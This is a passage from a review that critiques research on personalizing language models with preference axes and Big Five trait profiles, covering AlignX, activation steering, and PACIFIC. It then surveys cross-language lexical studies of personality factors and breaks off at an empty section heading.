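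Step 4 picks the preferred comment at random, so it does not record anyone's actual preference. Kumar and colleagues did have evidence of real preferences, although only of whole forums. They counted a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got at least twice as many upvotes. The AlignX procedure does not use the votes. Li and colleagues reason that different comments on a post reflect different tastes, so any of them can serve as someone's favourite. That is plausible for one pair of comments, but an axis exists in a population only if people's preferences correlate in a certain way, and random selection removes any trace of those correlations.

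The labels are based on very little evidence. In the worked example given to the labelling model, someone at a clinic is amused that a nurse asked about pregnancy right after hearing that both fallopian tubes had been removed. A commenter replies with a toilet joke. The example answers include low neuroticism and high extraversion for the commenter, both inferred from this one joke. They also include an acknowledgement that the comment cannot show whether the commenter likes painting.

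"Cannot show it" is presumably the middle of the three levels, since the levels must be ordered for the pipeline to work. A comment that reveals nothing about extraversion would then rank above a shy one, and preferring it to the shy one would count as a preference for extraversion.

### Users assembled from strangers' comments

Each example also needs a user whose history fits the preference. Li and colleagues call this history a persona and build it from up to three parts: 16 comments, 16 pairs of preferred and rejected comments, and a short written description.

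To find the 16 comments, the program draws other posts at random from the whole collection. It takes the comment in each post that is most similar to the preferred one, and keeps it if the similarity exceeds 0.6. It finds the 16 pairs in much the same way. Neither search can check who wrote a comment, because Kumar and colleagues had removed the identifiers. A "user" in the Reddit part of AlignX therefore combines comments that probably come from many people. Li and colleagues describe personas as proxies distilled from "a user's historical interactions", which does not match this procedure.

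The similarity threshold is also less demanding than it looks. Every comment has exactly one answer on each axis, so the cosine similarity between two lists equals the share of axes on which the answers match. Exceeding the 0.6 threshold therefore requires matches on more than 54 of the 90 axes. But most single comments give little information about most axes. Suppose one comment gives information on 15 axes and another on 15 different ones. Both are labelled "cannot show it" on the remaining 60, so their similarity is 60/90 ≈ 0.67, and they pass with no informative label in common. A further rule, the consistency criterion, requires the parts of the persona and the target preference to agree on at least one non-neutral axis.

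The written description has a different problem, which is that it is based on the answer a trained model will later have to predict. A language model sees the two comments in the target pair, is told which one is preferred, and describes who would be likely to prefer it. Less importantly, the description can include details that the comment doesn't support. In the worked example for this task, the preferred comment defends people who are trying to find a decent job and maybe move out of their parents' house, instead of having children they can't afford. The example's answer describes a well-educated founder of a tech startup, though nothing in the comment points to a founder.

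### Two training methods and one assumption

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in two ways. Both use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline.

The first method, in-context alignment, puts the persona into the prompt unchanged. The model has to infer the user's preferences from the comments, pairs and description.

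The second method, preference-bridged alignment, first converts the persona into explicit axes. In use, another language model marks each piece of evidence as positive, neutral or negative on every axis. The program converts these marks to 1, 0.5 and 0 and averages them for each axis. An average above one threshold makes the profile positive on that axis, and an average below another makes it negative. Fixed rules then turn the non-neutral axes into text, and only this text goes into the prompt.

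In the paper's main example, a parent asks for advice about a ten-year-old daughter with several learning difficulties. The parent's profile includes "Low Agreeableness", a concise style, a strong need for autonomy, a liking for parenting as a topic and a dislike of emotions. The response that supposedly suits this user tells the parent to get professional help and stop "expecting miracles from strangers on the internet". The rejected response is warm and suggests building on the daughter's love of theatre.

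AlignX changes the meaning of "agreeableness" twice. It first labels agreeableness as a trait of the person who wrote a comment, then compares two comments to treat it as a quality that a reader wants more or less of, and finally describes it as a trait of the reader. This works only if disagreeable people want disagreeable answers, and AlignX has no data on real readers that could test this.

Preference-bridged alignment also assumes that the profile does not depend on the conversation. Li and colleagues justify this by calling preferences "inherent characteristics that exist independently of specific conversation contexts". In a survey, Guan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, are less confident and attribute this common simplification, in AlignX and elsewhere, to the complexity of the alternative. They also note that someone who normally wants short answers may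 want a long one when the answer is highly professional, which a fixed profile can't express.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, make this assumption part of their definition of user-level personalization and point out that it lets a system infer preferences once and reuse them for every request. But using the whole profile every time can make results worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, had a model rewrite general written profiles for each type of task. The rewritten profiles were less than a quarter as long, and they improved results in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model. The average gain was 3.8 points. This suggests that preferences that matter in one conversation can mislead a model in another. It doesn't show that anyone's preferences reverse between tasks,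 since much of the gain may come from removing distractions.

### Results with constructed and real users

The main measure is alignment accuracy. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, the trained model is correct on a pair when

log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) > log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)

where π is the probability the trained model gives a response and π_ref is the probability from the original Llama model. The trained model has to favour the right response more than the original did, but it need not give it the higher probability. A model that differed from the original only at random would score about 50%.

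| Model | PRISM | P-Soups | AlignX test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no further training | 66.86% | 40.12% | 47.41% |
| In-context alignment | 68.17% | 63.33% | 75.19% |
| Preference-bridged, inferred axes | 55.86% | 81.69% | 71.10% |
| Preference-bridged, gold axes | – | – | 91.36% |

On the AlignX test set, accuracy rises from 71.10% to 91.36% when the gold profile replaces the inferred one. Li and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences is the hard part and that the model uses them well once it has them. Their data on the inferred profiles support the first claim. The inference step finds 87% of the axes that are positive in the gold profile, but only 36% of the axes it marks as positive are correct. For negative axes, the figures are 83% and 42%. Most of the positive and negative preferences marked in the inferred profiles are therefore wrong.

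The 91.36% is harder to interpret, because the gold profile comes from comparing the labels of the same two responses that the model has to rank. In effect, the model is given the information that the right response is less agreeable and more concise, and then picks the one that fits. Its success shows that the labels correspond to something a language model can recognize in text, but the score would be just as high if no one had preferences organized this way.

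The written descriptions inflate the other results on this test set in the same way. Preference-bridged alignment reaches 88.46% with only a description, compared with 57.83% with only comments and 59.66% with only preference pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to clearer signals in the descriptions. But the descriptions are clear because their writer had seen the answer, which a real user describing themselves would not have. The figures near 60% are a better guide to what the method can infer from behaviour.

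P-Soups, where explicit axes did best, comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*. It has three dimensions, each with two opposite instructions:

- Expertise: a response that a primary school pupil could understand, or one that only a doctoral student in the field could.
- Informativeness: a concise response, or one that leaves out no background.
- Style: a friendly and funny response, or an unfriendly one.

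Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 stand in for the human judges and choose between responses according to one instruction at a time. They call this "declarative" personalization and acknowledge that real people may not be bound by preferences defined in advance. In their version, Li and colleagues show the model four choices that follow one instruction, and the model has to apply that instruction to a fifth pair.

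Preference-bridged alignment does this well, and its profile can express the three dimensions as combinations of its own axes. When Li and colleagues reversed the preferences in both the evidence and the target, the tuned model reversed its ranking in 61% of cases, compared with 5% to 15% for untuned models. So explicit axes work well for recovering a consistent rule from a few examples, and every simulated user in P-Soups follows such a rule by design.

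PRISM is the only one of these benchmarks in which the evidence and the test pair come from the same real person talking to language models. On PRISM, preference-bridged alignment scored 11 points below Mistral, which had no training in personalization, and 12 below in-context alignment. In-context alignment's own score fell from 76.69% after training on 7% of AlignX to 68.17% after training on all of it. GPT-4, which read the same evidence and picked a response, was right in 83% of cases, although that is a different measure.

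Li and colleagues inspected PRISM and found that most of its choices reflect widely shared values, such as friendliness and empathy. If so, knowing the individual would add little, and a model tuned to detect unusual tastes could easily go wrong. This is a fair explanation of the low score, but it also means that the one test with real people does not support the ninety axes.

### What the audits checked

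In the first of several checks on the axes, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair across all 1.3 million examples. Of the 4,005 pairs, 99.65% had a correlation below 0.5, which they take as a sign that the axes capture largely independent aspects of preference.

Low correlations are weak evidence of that, since ninety columns of random numbers would have even lower ones. A better check is whether the axes that should be related are related. Li and colleagues identified 50 such pairs by hand, including abasement and deference, which are similar, and autonomy and deference, which are opposed. Yet the only strong correlation they report is 0.86, between abasement (accepting punishment) and aggression (inflicting it). They suggest that both may express one underlying trait. Another possibility is that the labelling model marks both when a comment contains hostility or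 pain. The correlations cannot distinguish these explanations because they describe labels on constructed examples, not people's answers.

Two preference measures can share a name and be almost unrelated, even within one language and one dataset. To test whether their models adapt to unfamiliar preferences, Li and colleagues added two new axes, humor (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical). The trained models reached about 54% on these, compared with 52% for a model without AlignX training. To show that the axes were new, they reported that neither had a correlation above 0.1 with any of the original ninety dimensions. But those ninety already included "humor" as a content tag. Presumably the tag records a liking for humor as a topic, while the new axis records a liking for witty answers.

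The second check was on the labels. Four annotators with excellent English marked preference directions for 500 examples. They agreed with each other 90% of the time, and the language model agreed with their consensus 85% of the time. GPT-4 relabelled 100 examples and agreed with the original labels in 85% of cases. These figures show that different readers draw similar conclusions from a comment, but not that the conclusions are true of the commenter, since no commenter filled in a personality questionnaire. Simple agreement is also easier to reach when "neutral" is usually the right answer.

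Human judges also compared the trained models' responses with the original Llama model's, choosing which response fit a given persona. They preferred preference-bridged responses in 50% of cases and the original in 40%, with the rest tied. Because the judges were matching responses to a persona, this comparison also tests how well the models follow a description.

The closest the paper comes to comparing groups is a table of gender and succorance, the wish to be cared for. Succorance was positive in 49.9% of examples with one gender label and 48.2% of those with the other. Li and colleagues conclude that the data do not introduce bias, but the gender labels were guesses based on comments. Even with correct gender labels, similar percentages would not show that the dimension works the same way for women and men, because bias in the succorance labels can cancel out a real difference.

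Li and colleagues report no comparison between countries, languages or cultures. Their data would not have allowed one, because the text is all in English and there is no record of where commenters live. Posting in a forum such as r/ukpolitics is only weak evidence of where someone lives, since anyone can post there.

### What invariance would require

To test invariance in AlignX, researchers would need several comments from each person, that person's country and language, and more than one label per axis. Because the labelling model would be part of the measuring instrument, a failed test might mean that groups differ in how their preferences are organized, or only that the model labels one group's comments less accurately.

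Configural invariance would require the same labels to go together in every population. For example, AlignX defines the need for autonomy as resisting influence from others and pursuing independence and self-reliance. Researchers could have the model rate these separately, then check whether people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. In some populations this pattern might not hold, since a person could value self-reliance in money matters and still gladly follow their parents' advice. AlignX combines all of these in one question, so its data cannot show whether they go together.

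Metric invariance would require a given increase in the need for autonomy to raise the label by the same amount in every population. This would fail if the model detected that need mainly from phrases common among Americans, because people elsewhere would then receive similar labels even if their need for autonomy differed widely.

Scalar invariance would require people with equal needs to receive equal labels on average. Suppose people in two countries are equally agreeable, but those in the second usually phrase criticism more bluntly. The model might then label 40% of comments from the first country and 60% from the second as low in agreeableness, and the rest as high.

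AlignX sets the overall direction for a persona's 16 comments by majority vote, which reduces random errors but magnifies such a bias because it points the same way in every comment. If two users are equally agreeable, but each comment has a 40% chance of the label "low" for one user and a 60% chance for the other, the chance that at least 9 of the 16 comments get that label is 14% for the first user and 72% for the second. A difference of 20 percentage points between comments becomes one of 58 points between users.

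Strict invariance would also require the labels to be equally noisy in every group. This might not hold for people writing in a second language, if the model labels their tone less reliably.

The human audit offers little protection against these failures. Annotators who share the model's idea of what an agreeable comment sounds like would misread comments from the second country in the same way, and their agreement with the model would remain high. An independent standard is necessary, such as the commenters' own answers to a questionnaire that has itself passed these tests.

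### Judging the axes by prediction

Li and colleagues in effect judge their axes by a different standard, which is whether the resulting models predict preferences. They say the axes need not be independent, because related axes only make the list somewhat redundant. They deliberately kept similar and opposed axes for the nuances each adds, and general axes alongside specific ones for full coverage. They describe the list as extensible and its three-way scale as a simplification that could be refined. In-context alignment doesn't use the axes after training, and preference-bridged alignment uses them as an intermediate step.

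For an engineer this is a reasonable standard. Axes with meaningless names would still be useful if they improved predictions for people in every country, and a developer could check that without first establishing what the axes measure. But Li and colleagues also recommend explicit axes for interpretability and control, and both depend on what the axes mean. A user who sees "high need for deference" in a profile can correct it only if they understand the phrase to mean what the system uses it to represent.

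The evidence so far that these dimensions predict preferences comes mostly from users whose preferences were constructed on the same dimensions, or from GPT-4 following instructions. Li and colleagues say that AlignX contains little real interaction between people and language models and is mainly a testbed. They say their method could be applied to data from real interactions once it is available, which would be a much stronger test, especially with accuracy reported separately for each country.

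Some of the same researchers have since tried doing without a fixed list of dimensions. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize a user's history in prose, which a second model uses to choose a response. The second model chose correctly 75% of the time on AlignX, and 78%, 86% and 83% of the time on the three P-Soups dimensions. These scores count correct choices, so they are not directly comparable with alignment accuracy, but they suggest that prose can do about as well as ninety axes even on the benchmark that suited the axes best. A summary saying that Ben likes "direct" answers would be as ambiguous as his score of 0.9, but it could add that he means short ones.

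## Big Five scores used as user profiles

AlignX labels a person's extraversion from one Reddit comment. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires tested and revised over decades, so a system that starts from questionnaire answers should have sounder scores. The Big Five are the usual choice of traits. People high in openness like new ideas and experiences, conscientious people are organized and dependable, extraverts are sociable and energetic, agreeable people are kind and trusting, and people high in neuroticism worry and get upset easily. Each trait is a scale, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

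Two research teams have turned these traits into user profiles. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) shifts a model's internal activations until the model answers a personality questionnaire like a particular person. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses traits to decide which of a user's past preferences to give a model. Both teams assume that traits indicate what people want from an assistant.

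### Making a model answer like one person

Zhu and colleagues aim to match an individual's preferences by "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making". Their dataset has answers from 307,313 people to two Big Five questionnaires, one with 120 items and one with 300. Respondents say how accurately statements such as "Trust others" or "Worry about things" describe them. Another 18,192 people answered 27 questions about the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

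The method changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and leaves its trained weights alone. It works on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each person, it has four steps:

1. The program turns statements from the person's questionnaire into questions ("Do you agree?"), adds the answer "Yes" or "No", and records the activations of every head.
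2. For each head, it trains a simple classifier to tell the two answers apart from the activations, then checks the classifier on recordings held back from training.
3. It keeps the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. In the researchers' tests, 24 heads worked best.
4. Whenever the model writes, the program pushes these heads in the direction that separates the answers. It searches for the size of push, α, that brings the model's questionnaire answers closest to the person's.

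This takes about 1,000 stored numbers per person and far fewer resources than training a separate model for everyone. The push also affects ordinary conversation. In one example, a conscientious introvert asks how to prepare for a job interview. With no push, the model's answer is to practise with a friend. At α = 4, the answer is a nine-step plan that includes rehearsing alone first. At α = 7, it includes a spreadsheet of answers and a trial run of the journey.

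### Who answered the questionnaires

The Big Five respondents were volunteers who took the tests online between 1998 and 2019. About 60% were female, the average age was 25, and 42% were aged 10 to 20. Of the respondents, 212,625 (69%) were from the United States. Including Canada (21,798), the United Kingdom (16,489) and Australia (10,400) raises the share to 85%. The demographic breakdown covers age, gender and country, but not language.

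Zhu and colleagues say their respondents' geographical diversity makes the findings generalizable "across different cultural contexts". In an earlier preprint with the same title, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) were more cautious, warning that the many young and female respondents could skew the data toward their own values and interests, and that multiple-choice answers may miss nuance. That caution seems right, because even the respondents from India and China were willing to spend half an hour or more on a personality website, and they may differ a good deal from their compatriots.

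The published paper reports results for 18 countries. For agreeableness, the average gap between the model's answers and the person's ranged from 1.04 points in Singapore to 1.50 in the Netherlands. Zhu and colleagues offer cultural explanations for these differences, but the gaps cannot show whether the questionnaire is invariant across countries, because each model is compared only with the person it copies. A model also scores better if it copies a person's tendency to agree with any statement, even though that tendency makes trait scores less comparable.

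### What counted as success

The main measure is the same gap, the average distance between the model's answer and the person's on a five-point scale. A gap of 0 means every answer matches, and 4 is the worst possible result. With the method, Llama-3-8B's gaps ranged from 0.72 for openness to 0.98 for neuroticism. For comparison, a model that always chose the middle option would have a gap of 1.2 if the person's answers were spread evenly over the five options.

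The five gaps add up to 4.41. Putting the person's answers in the prompt instead gave a total of 5.96 with the same model and 4.42 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also much better at copying Dark Triad answers (2.39 against 4.48 over the three traits). A model can therefore predict much of a longer questionnaire from a short one, and activation shifts help a small model do this. But these results only test predictions of how people describe themselves, not of which responses they like.

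Zhu and colleagues tested that in a smaller experiment. Three evaluators aged 25 to 35, two from computer science and one a psychologist, completed the 120-item questionnaire. The researchers tuned Llama-3-70B to each evaluator's answers. The evaluators then compared the tuned and original models' responses to 300 general requests, without knowing which model had written which response. They preferred the tuned model 38% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and the other 31% were ties. When the researchers reversed the questionnaire answers before tuning, the evaluators preferred the tuned model 29% of the time and the original 38% of the time.

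The reversed version is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that any push at all improves the responses. But if all three evaluators were fairly conscientious, reversing their answers would produce a careless assistant, which anyone might dislike. Zhu and colleagues found that pushing a model toward conscientiousness raised its accuracy on a set of maths word problems from 73.5% to 74.2%, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 72.8%. A better control would have each evaluator judge an assistant tuned to one of the other evaluators. Three people are also too few to establish a link between traits and preferences in any population.

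### Preferences sorted by trait

Zhao and colleagues start by observing that people can guess what a friend would want in situations they have never discussed. If a friend likes new experiences but finds parties draining, you might suggest an activity for two, even if the friend once mentioned a rooftop mixer. A system that searches past conversations by topic would find that mention and recommend the mixer.

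The researchers first tested the idea on PrefEval, an existing benchmark of 1,000 invented preferences. Each comes with a question and four possible answers, one of which fits the preference. A language model rated every preference and answer from 1 to 7 on each Big Five trait. The researchers then hid the relevant preference from the model being tested and showed it five preferences about other subjects. These five either had a mix of trait labels or all shared the hidden preference's label.

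PrefEval has few examples for some traits, so Zhao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,200 new preferences with questions, 120 for the high end and 120 for the low end of each trait. The table gives the share of questions that models answered correctly. For the last column, the models saw the trait labels of the preferences and answers but not the text of the preferences.

| Questions and model | No history | Mixed traits | Matched traits | Trait labels only |
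|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | 46.25% | 67.50% | 82.50% | 48.33% |
| PACIFIC, Gemma 3 4B | 25.75% | 29.25% | 63.00% | 37.75% |
| PACIFIC, GPT-4o-mini | 50.50% | 63.50% | 97.50% | 97.25% |
| PACIFIC, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.00% | 61.50% | 99.25% | 97.75% |

On PrefEval, preferences matched by trait raised accuracy by 36 points compared with no history. Mixed preferences raised it by 21 points, which Zhao and colleagues call a slight improvement, so matching by trait added only 15 points. Adding two mismatched preferences to the five matched ones lowered accuracy to 72.92%.

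### How much of the gain is built in

Most of the gain on the new dataset comes from how Zhao and colleagues chose the evaluation examples. They keep only examples in which the right answer has the same trait label as the hidden preference and no wrong answer clearly has that label. In one example, the hidden preference is for standing close to the stage at concerts, and the question is how to get tickets for a music festival. The right answer, a front-stage pass, scores 7 on extraversion, and the other three score 2. The matched history consists of other extraverted preferences, so a model that follows this pattern and picks the extraverted answer will be right.

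The last column of the table confirms this. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini scored over 97% by matching labels, without reading any preferences. Gemma, a much smaller model, did badly because it tended to choose answers labelled high on a trait even when the profile was low on that trait.

PrefEval is a fairer test because its questions and answers existed before anyone labelled them. Labels alone hardly helped there, so the models must have used the content of the preferences. But the researchers still built each PrefEval user by grouping statements by trait. This assumes, for example, that people who like standing near the stage also tend to like group holidays, which may not be true or may vary between countries. The 15 points therefore show how much a model could gain if users' preferences followed the trait labels, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they do.

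Real users' histories also mix preferences linked to different traits, since everyone has a position on all five. To handle this, Zhao and colleagues trained a search tool to find trait-matched preferences without labels. Gemma answered 43% of the PACIFIC questions correctly with this tool, 30% with an ordinary search tool, and 63% when the researchers did the matching. They trained the tool on the same kind of trait labels, so this gain also depends on the labels describing people accurately.

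As a check, fifteen annotators, including doctoral students, engineers and data analysts, each took a Big Five test and received 25 preferences with questions that matched their dominant trait. They picked the intended answer 78% of the time when asked which one best fit the stated preference. This mainly shows that the questions are clear, because the annotators could read the preference. In 91% of cases, they then said that they themselves would prefer the intended answer to the other three.

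The second result involves people's own preferences, but it doesn't include a comparison with people at the other end of the trait. If introverts would also choose the front-stage pass, the 91% reflects the appeal of the pass, not extraversion. Some of the intended answers seem to be attractive or easy to guess, since GPT-4o-mini chose correctly half the time with no information about the user, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

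### Reading traits from text

A product that uses trait profiles without a questionnaire must infer them from what users write. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma to do this from stated preferences, it was right 54.5% of the time. It correctly identified all high scorers but at most 40% of low scorers. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback makes models less likely to describe users in ways that sound negative, such as calling someone who likes routine low in openness. If so, the errors would be more common in populations where more people like routine.

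Comparisons with questionnaire scores give mixed results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) used 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three language models produced consistent scores when given the same interview again, but the highest correlation with people's own questionnaire scores was 0.27, which means the inferred scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in those scores. The low correlation may be partly due to the questionnaire, which has only ten items for five traits and so measures each trait with a good deal of error.

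Guided conversation seems to work better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot could ask follow-up questions when an answer was unclear, and its scores correlated between 0.38 and 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire. Average scores were equivalent for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, but differed significantly for agreeableness and extraversion. Participants rated both methods as equally accurate, about 4 out of 5, so asking users whether a profile seems right would not have revealed these differences.

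These correlations describe whole samples, so they could hide large differences between groups. They also do not reflect constant errors. If a model rated everyone in one country a point too low on agreeableness, the correlation within that country would not change. Questionnaire scores could reveal the error only if they were comparable between countries, but Big Five questionnaires have not produced the same five factors everywhere.

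### From a trait to a preferred response

A validated questionnaire supports the trait score in the populations where psychologists validated it, but it does not by itself show which response a person will prefer. For example, the two systems would use the same neuroticism score in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues make the assistant answer more like a worrier. Zhao and colleagues reject this for neuroticism and assume that anxious people want safety and guarantees, such as a three-hour layover instead of a tight 45-minute one. For the other four traits, they assume that people like what resembles them.

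The largest direct test, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), found little support for the idea that people prefer assistants with personalities like their own. It measured the extraversion of 1,000 people with a standard questionnaire. Each person then spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 instructed to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for or against. People clearly preferred assistants that shared their opinions, but matching their personality had weak or no effect. Introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent, so giving them one based on their score would have made things worse for them. The experiment covered only one trait, though, and people rated a single assistant instead of choosing between responses.

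*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found smaller differences in the expected direction. People who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust one assistant, Titan, and to be more willing to delegate to it. People with the opposite balance tended to favour another, Europa. These differences appeared mostly in trust and delegation.

Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, report much larger effects, but from only 32 students. They sorted the students into four Keirsey types, which are a simplified form of the Myers–Briggs categories, not Big Five scores. Each student used either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 for four tasks. "Rationals" rated GPT-4 higher (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5) and "Idealists" rated Claude higher (4.4 against 3.6), while the overall averages were almost identical. But only four students of each type used each model,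 so one student rating a point higher could move an average by a quarter of a point.

What people like may also differ from what helps them. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 Americans with AI agents that had randomly assigned Big Five profiles, and had each pair make advertisements. Some pairings affected the quality of the ads, and the worst, an extraverted person with a conscientious AI, lowered it by 0.39 standard deviations. But no pairing had a statistically reliable effect on how participants rated the teamwork, although Ju and Aral note that their sample was too small to detect slight effects. A system that learned only from users' ratings might therefore never learn which pairings produced better ads.

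Their results also show how a trait can predict ratings without being useful for personalization. Conscientious and agreeable participants reported better teamwork on average across the different AIs. Someone who studied a single assistant would find that agreeableness predicts satisfaction, but would not learn which response to give an agreeable person. To guide that choice, the trait has to predict a difference in ratings between responses.

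We found no preprints since 2025 that test whether the same Big Five score predicts the same choice of response in two countries. The closest evidence is Ju and Aral's exploratory finding that the effects of AI personality on ad quality varied with participants' country of origin. However, their sample was designed to represent the United States, and they measured ad quality rather than preference.

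## Trait words sorted separately in a dozen languages

The Big Five began as a way of sorting English words. Psychologists reasoned that if people often need to tell brave neighbours from timid ones, their language will have words for the difference, and probably several. A dictionary would then be a rough record of the differences that matter to the language's speakers. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed nearly 18,000 such words from an English dictionary, and later researchers sorted smaller selections into five groups. Other researchers have since started from dictionaries of Hungarian, Korean, Maa and other languages, and many did not find the same five groups.

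### From a dictionary to a set of factors

This method is the lexical approach. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Personality Structure in East and West Africa*, list its four steps:

1. Researchers extract from a dictionary all the words for psychological differences between people.
2. They drop synonyms and rare words until a manageable number remain, usually a few hundred.
3. Participants rate how well each word describes them, or someone they know.
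4. The researchers use factor analysis to find out which words go together, as "talkative" and "lively" often do.

Saucier (2009) explains in *What Are the Most Important Dimensions of Personality* that translating a finished questionnaire is an easier test of universality than a lexical study. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions about sociability and none about diligence. People almost anywhere will answer the ten questions fairly consistently, so a sociability factor will appear even where people seldom discuss sociability and care far more about who works hard. The answers could not reveal the missing diligence factor. Many different models could pass this test, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be universal. In a lexical study, a factor appears only if local people have words for it and use them together.

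Each language has its own list of words, so researchers have no common set of items whose loadings and intercepts they could hold equal. Lexical studies can therefore show whether a similar axis exists in two populations, but not whether a score of 0.9 means the same in both.

### Ninety-one comparisons

De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010) ran the largest test of this kind in *Only Three Factors of Personality Description Are Fully Replicable Across Languages*. They took one trait taxonomy from each of 14 lexical studies, covering 12 languages. From each taxonomy they extracted one factor, then two, and so on up to six, which gave 294 factors. They then compared all 91 pairs of taxonomies.

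For each pair of studies, they used only the words the two had in common. They first turned one study's factors to align with the other's, which is called Procrustes rotation. This is legitimate because factors, like the axes of a map, can be turned together without changing the positions of the words. Without this step, two studies could look different just because their axes pointed in slightly different directions. They then calculated congruence coefficients, which measure how similar the loadings are.

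On average across the 91 pairs, three-factor solutions replicated but solutions with more factors did not. The rotation makes this result more convincing because it gave each pair of studies the best chance to agree.

*Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) gives congruence figures for the larger factor solutions. In a 2008 comparison of six-factor solutions from 13 lexical studies, matched factors had an average congruence of 0.75. Earlier comparisons of five-factor solutions also averaged roughly 0.75. Both averages are well below the 0.90 or 0.95 that researchers usually require before they call two factors the same.

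To see what a coefficient of 0.75 could mean, suppose the agreeableness factor in each of two languages consists of 20 words with equal loadings, and 15 of the words are the same. If the other five in each language have loadings of zero in the other, the coefficient is 15/20 = 0.75. The two factors clearly resemble each other, but a quarter of the words that make up agreeableness in one language are not part of it in the other.

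The five odd words may be translation errors. If a Hungarian word that means "gentle" were translated as "weak", it would seem to belong to a different factor even if Hungarians and Germans saw character in the same way. Such errors matter because there are few words to compare. According to Saucier, typically only about 30% of the words in one study correspond to words in another. Two studies with 400 words each would then share about 120, or 20 for each of six factors, so five bad translations per factor would lower a perfect match to 0.75.

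But words drop out when they have no counterpart in another language, and such words are more likely to describe something that matters mainly to speakers of the original language. Comparing only the shared words therefore probably makes languages look more alike than they are. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which is larger.

### Where the five factors come apart

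Some of the Big Five factors recur across languages more consistently than others. *The Substantive Nature Of Psycholexical Personality Factors* (2002) compared the content of the factors in six European studies and found that conscientiousness was the most general. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (DeRaad and Peabody, 2005) found that extraversion and agreeableness often split in two, and that emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and intellect often did not form coherent factors. When DeRaad and Peabody extracted three factors from the same studies, the split factors generally recombined.

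Intellect, which corresponds roughly to openness in questionnaires, is the clearest case. *Take 2 personality factors* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2018) lists the main words of each factor in 11 taxonomies. The table shows what appeared in place of intellect in seven of them.

| Study | Words at one end | Words at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| English | intelligent, complex | simple, unintellectual |
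| German | clever, talented | weak in thinking, ungifted |
| Dutch | critical, deep | docile, uncritical |
| Italian (Rome) | nonconformistic, progressive | traditional, devout |
| Italian (Trieste) | sincere, trustworthy | lying, hypocritical |
| Hungarian | veracious, fair | conceited, hypocritical |
| Greek | abject, inhuman | – |

De Raad and colleagues count the first four factors as versions of intellect, but a user profile would mean something different depending on which one it was built on. A devout and brilliant engineer would score high on the German factor and low on the Roman one. The last three studies have no such factor.

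The two Italian studies show why differences between taxonomies shouldn't all be attributed to culture. Their participants spoke the same language, yet one study produced a factor about nonconformity and the other a factor about honesty. The Trieste researchers used 369 words and self-ratings, while the Rome researchers used 285 words and added ratings by acquaintances. De Raad and colleagues say that such differences in method may explain part of the variation between taxonomies.

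Whether the Big Five appear can depend on which words researchers include, as well as on the language. Most researchers remove strongly evaluative words, such as "wicked" and "impressive", and words for moods, because they want neutral descriptions of lasting traits. Saucier reviewed eight studies that kept more of these words, two of them in English, and none reproduced the Big Five.

### Merging the studies

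In *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, De Raad, Barelds and colleagues tried to find one structure for everybody instead of comparing studies in pairs, which leaves 91 results to average. They translated the words of 11 taxonomies into English and merged the ratings of 7,104 people into a single table with 1,993 different words. Then they looked for the factors that best fit all the studies at once. Three stood out: dynamism (being energetic and enterprising), affiliation (being kind and helpful) and order (being organized and systematic).

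Much of that table was empty because nobody had rated words missing from their own language's list. Of the 1,993 words, 1,071 occurred in only one language. *Take 2 personality factors* dropped these and kept the 922 that occurred in at least two. It found two factors, dynamism and affiliation, in the merged data and in each of the 11 taxonomies separately.

Even these two factors, dynamism and affiliation, do not have quite the same content in every language. Dynamism usually resembles extraversion, but in German it consists of words such as "self-confident" and "knowledgeable", and it correlates 0.73 with the German intellect factor and only 0.56 with extraversion. The place of emotional stability varies even more. It correlated substantially with dynamism in five taxonomies and with affiliation in two, so being calm counts toward dynamism in some languages and affiliation in others.

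The two-factor result also holds outside this mostly European collection. In *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues chose languages that were as different as possible, including Chinese, Turkish, Filipino and two African languages. One factor was about getting along with others and included words such as "honest", "kind", "obedient" and "responsible". The other contrasted "active", "brave" and "bold" with "timid", "weak" and "shy". If researchers allow only one factor, it separates good qualities from bad ones.

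### Replies from defenders of five and six factors

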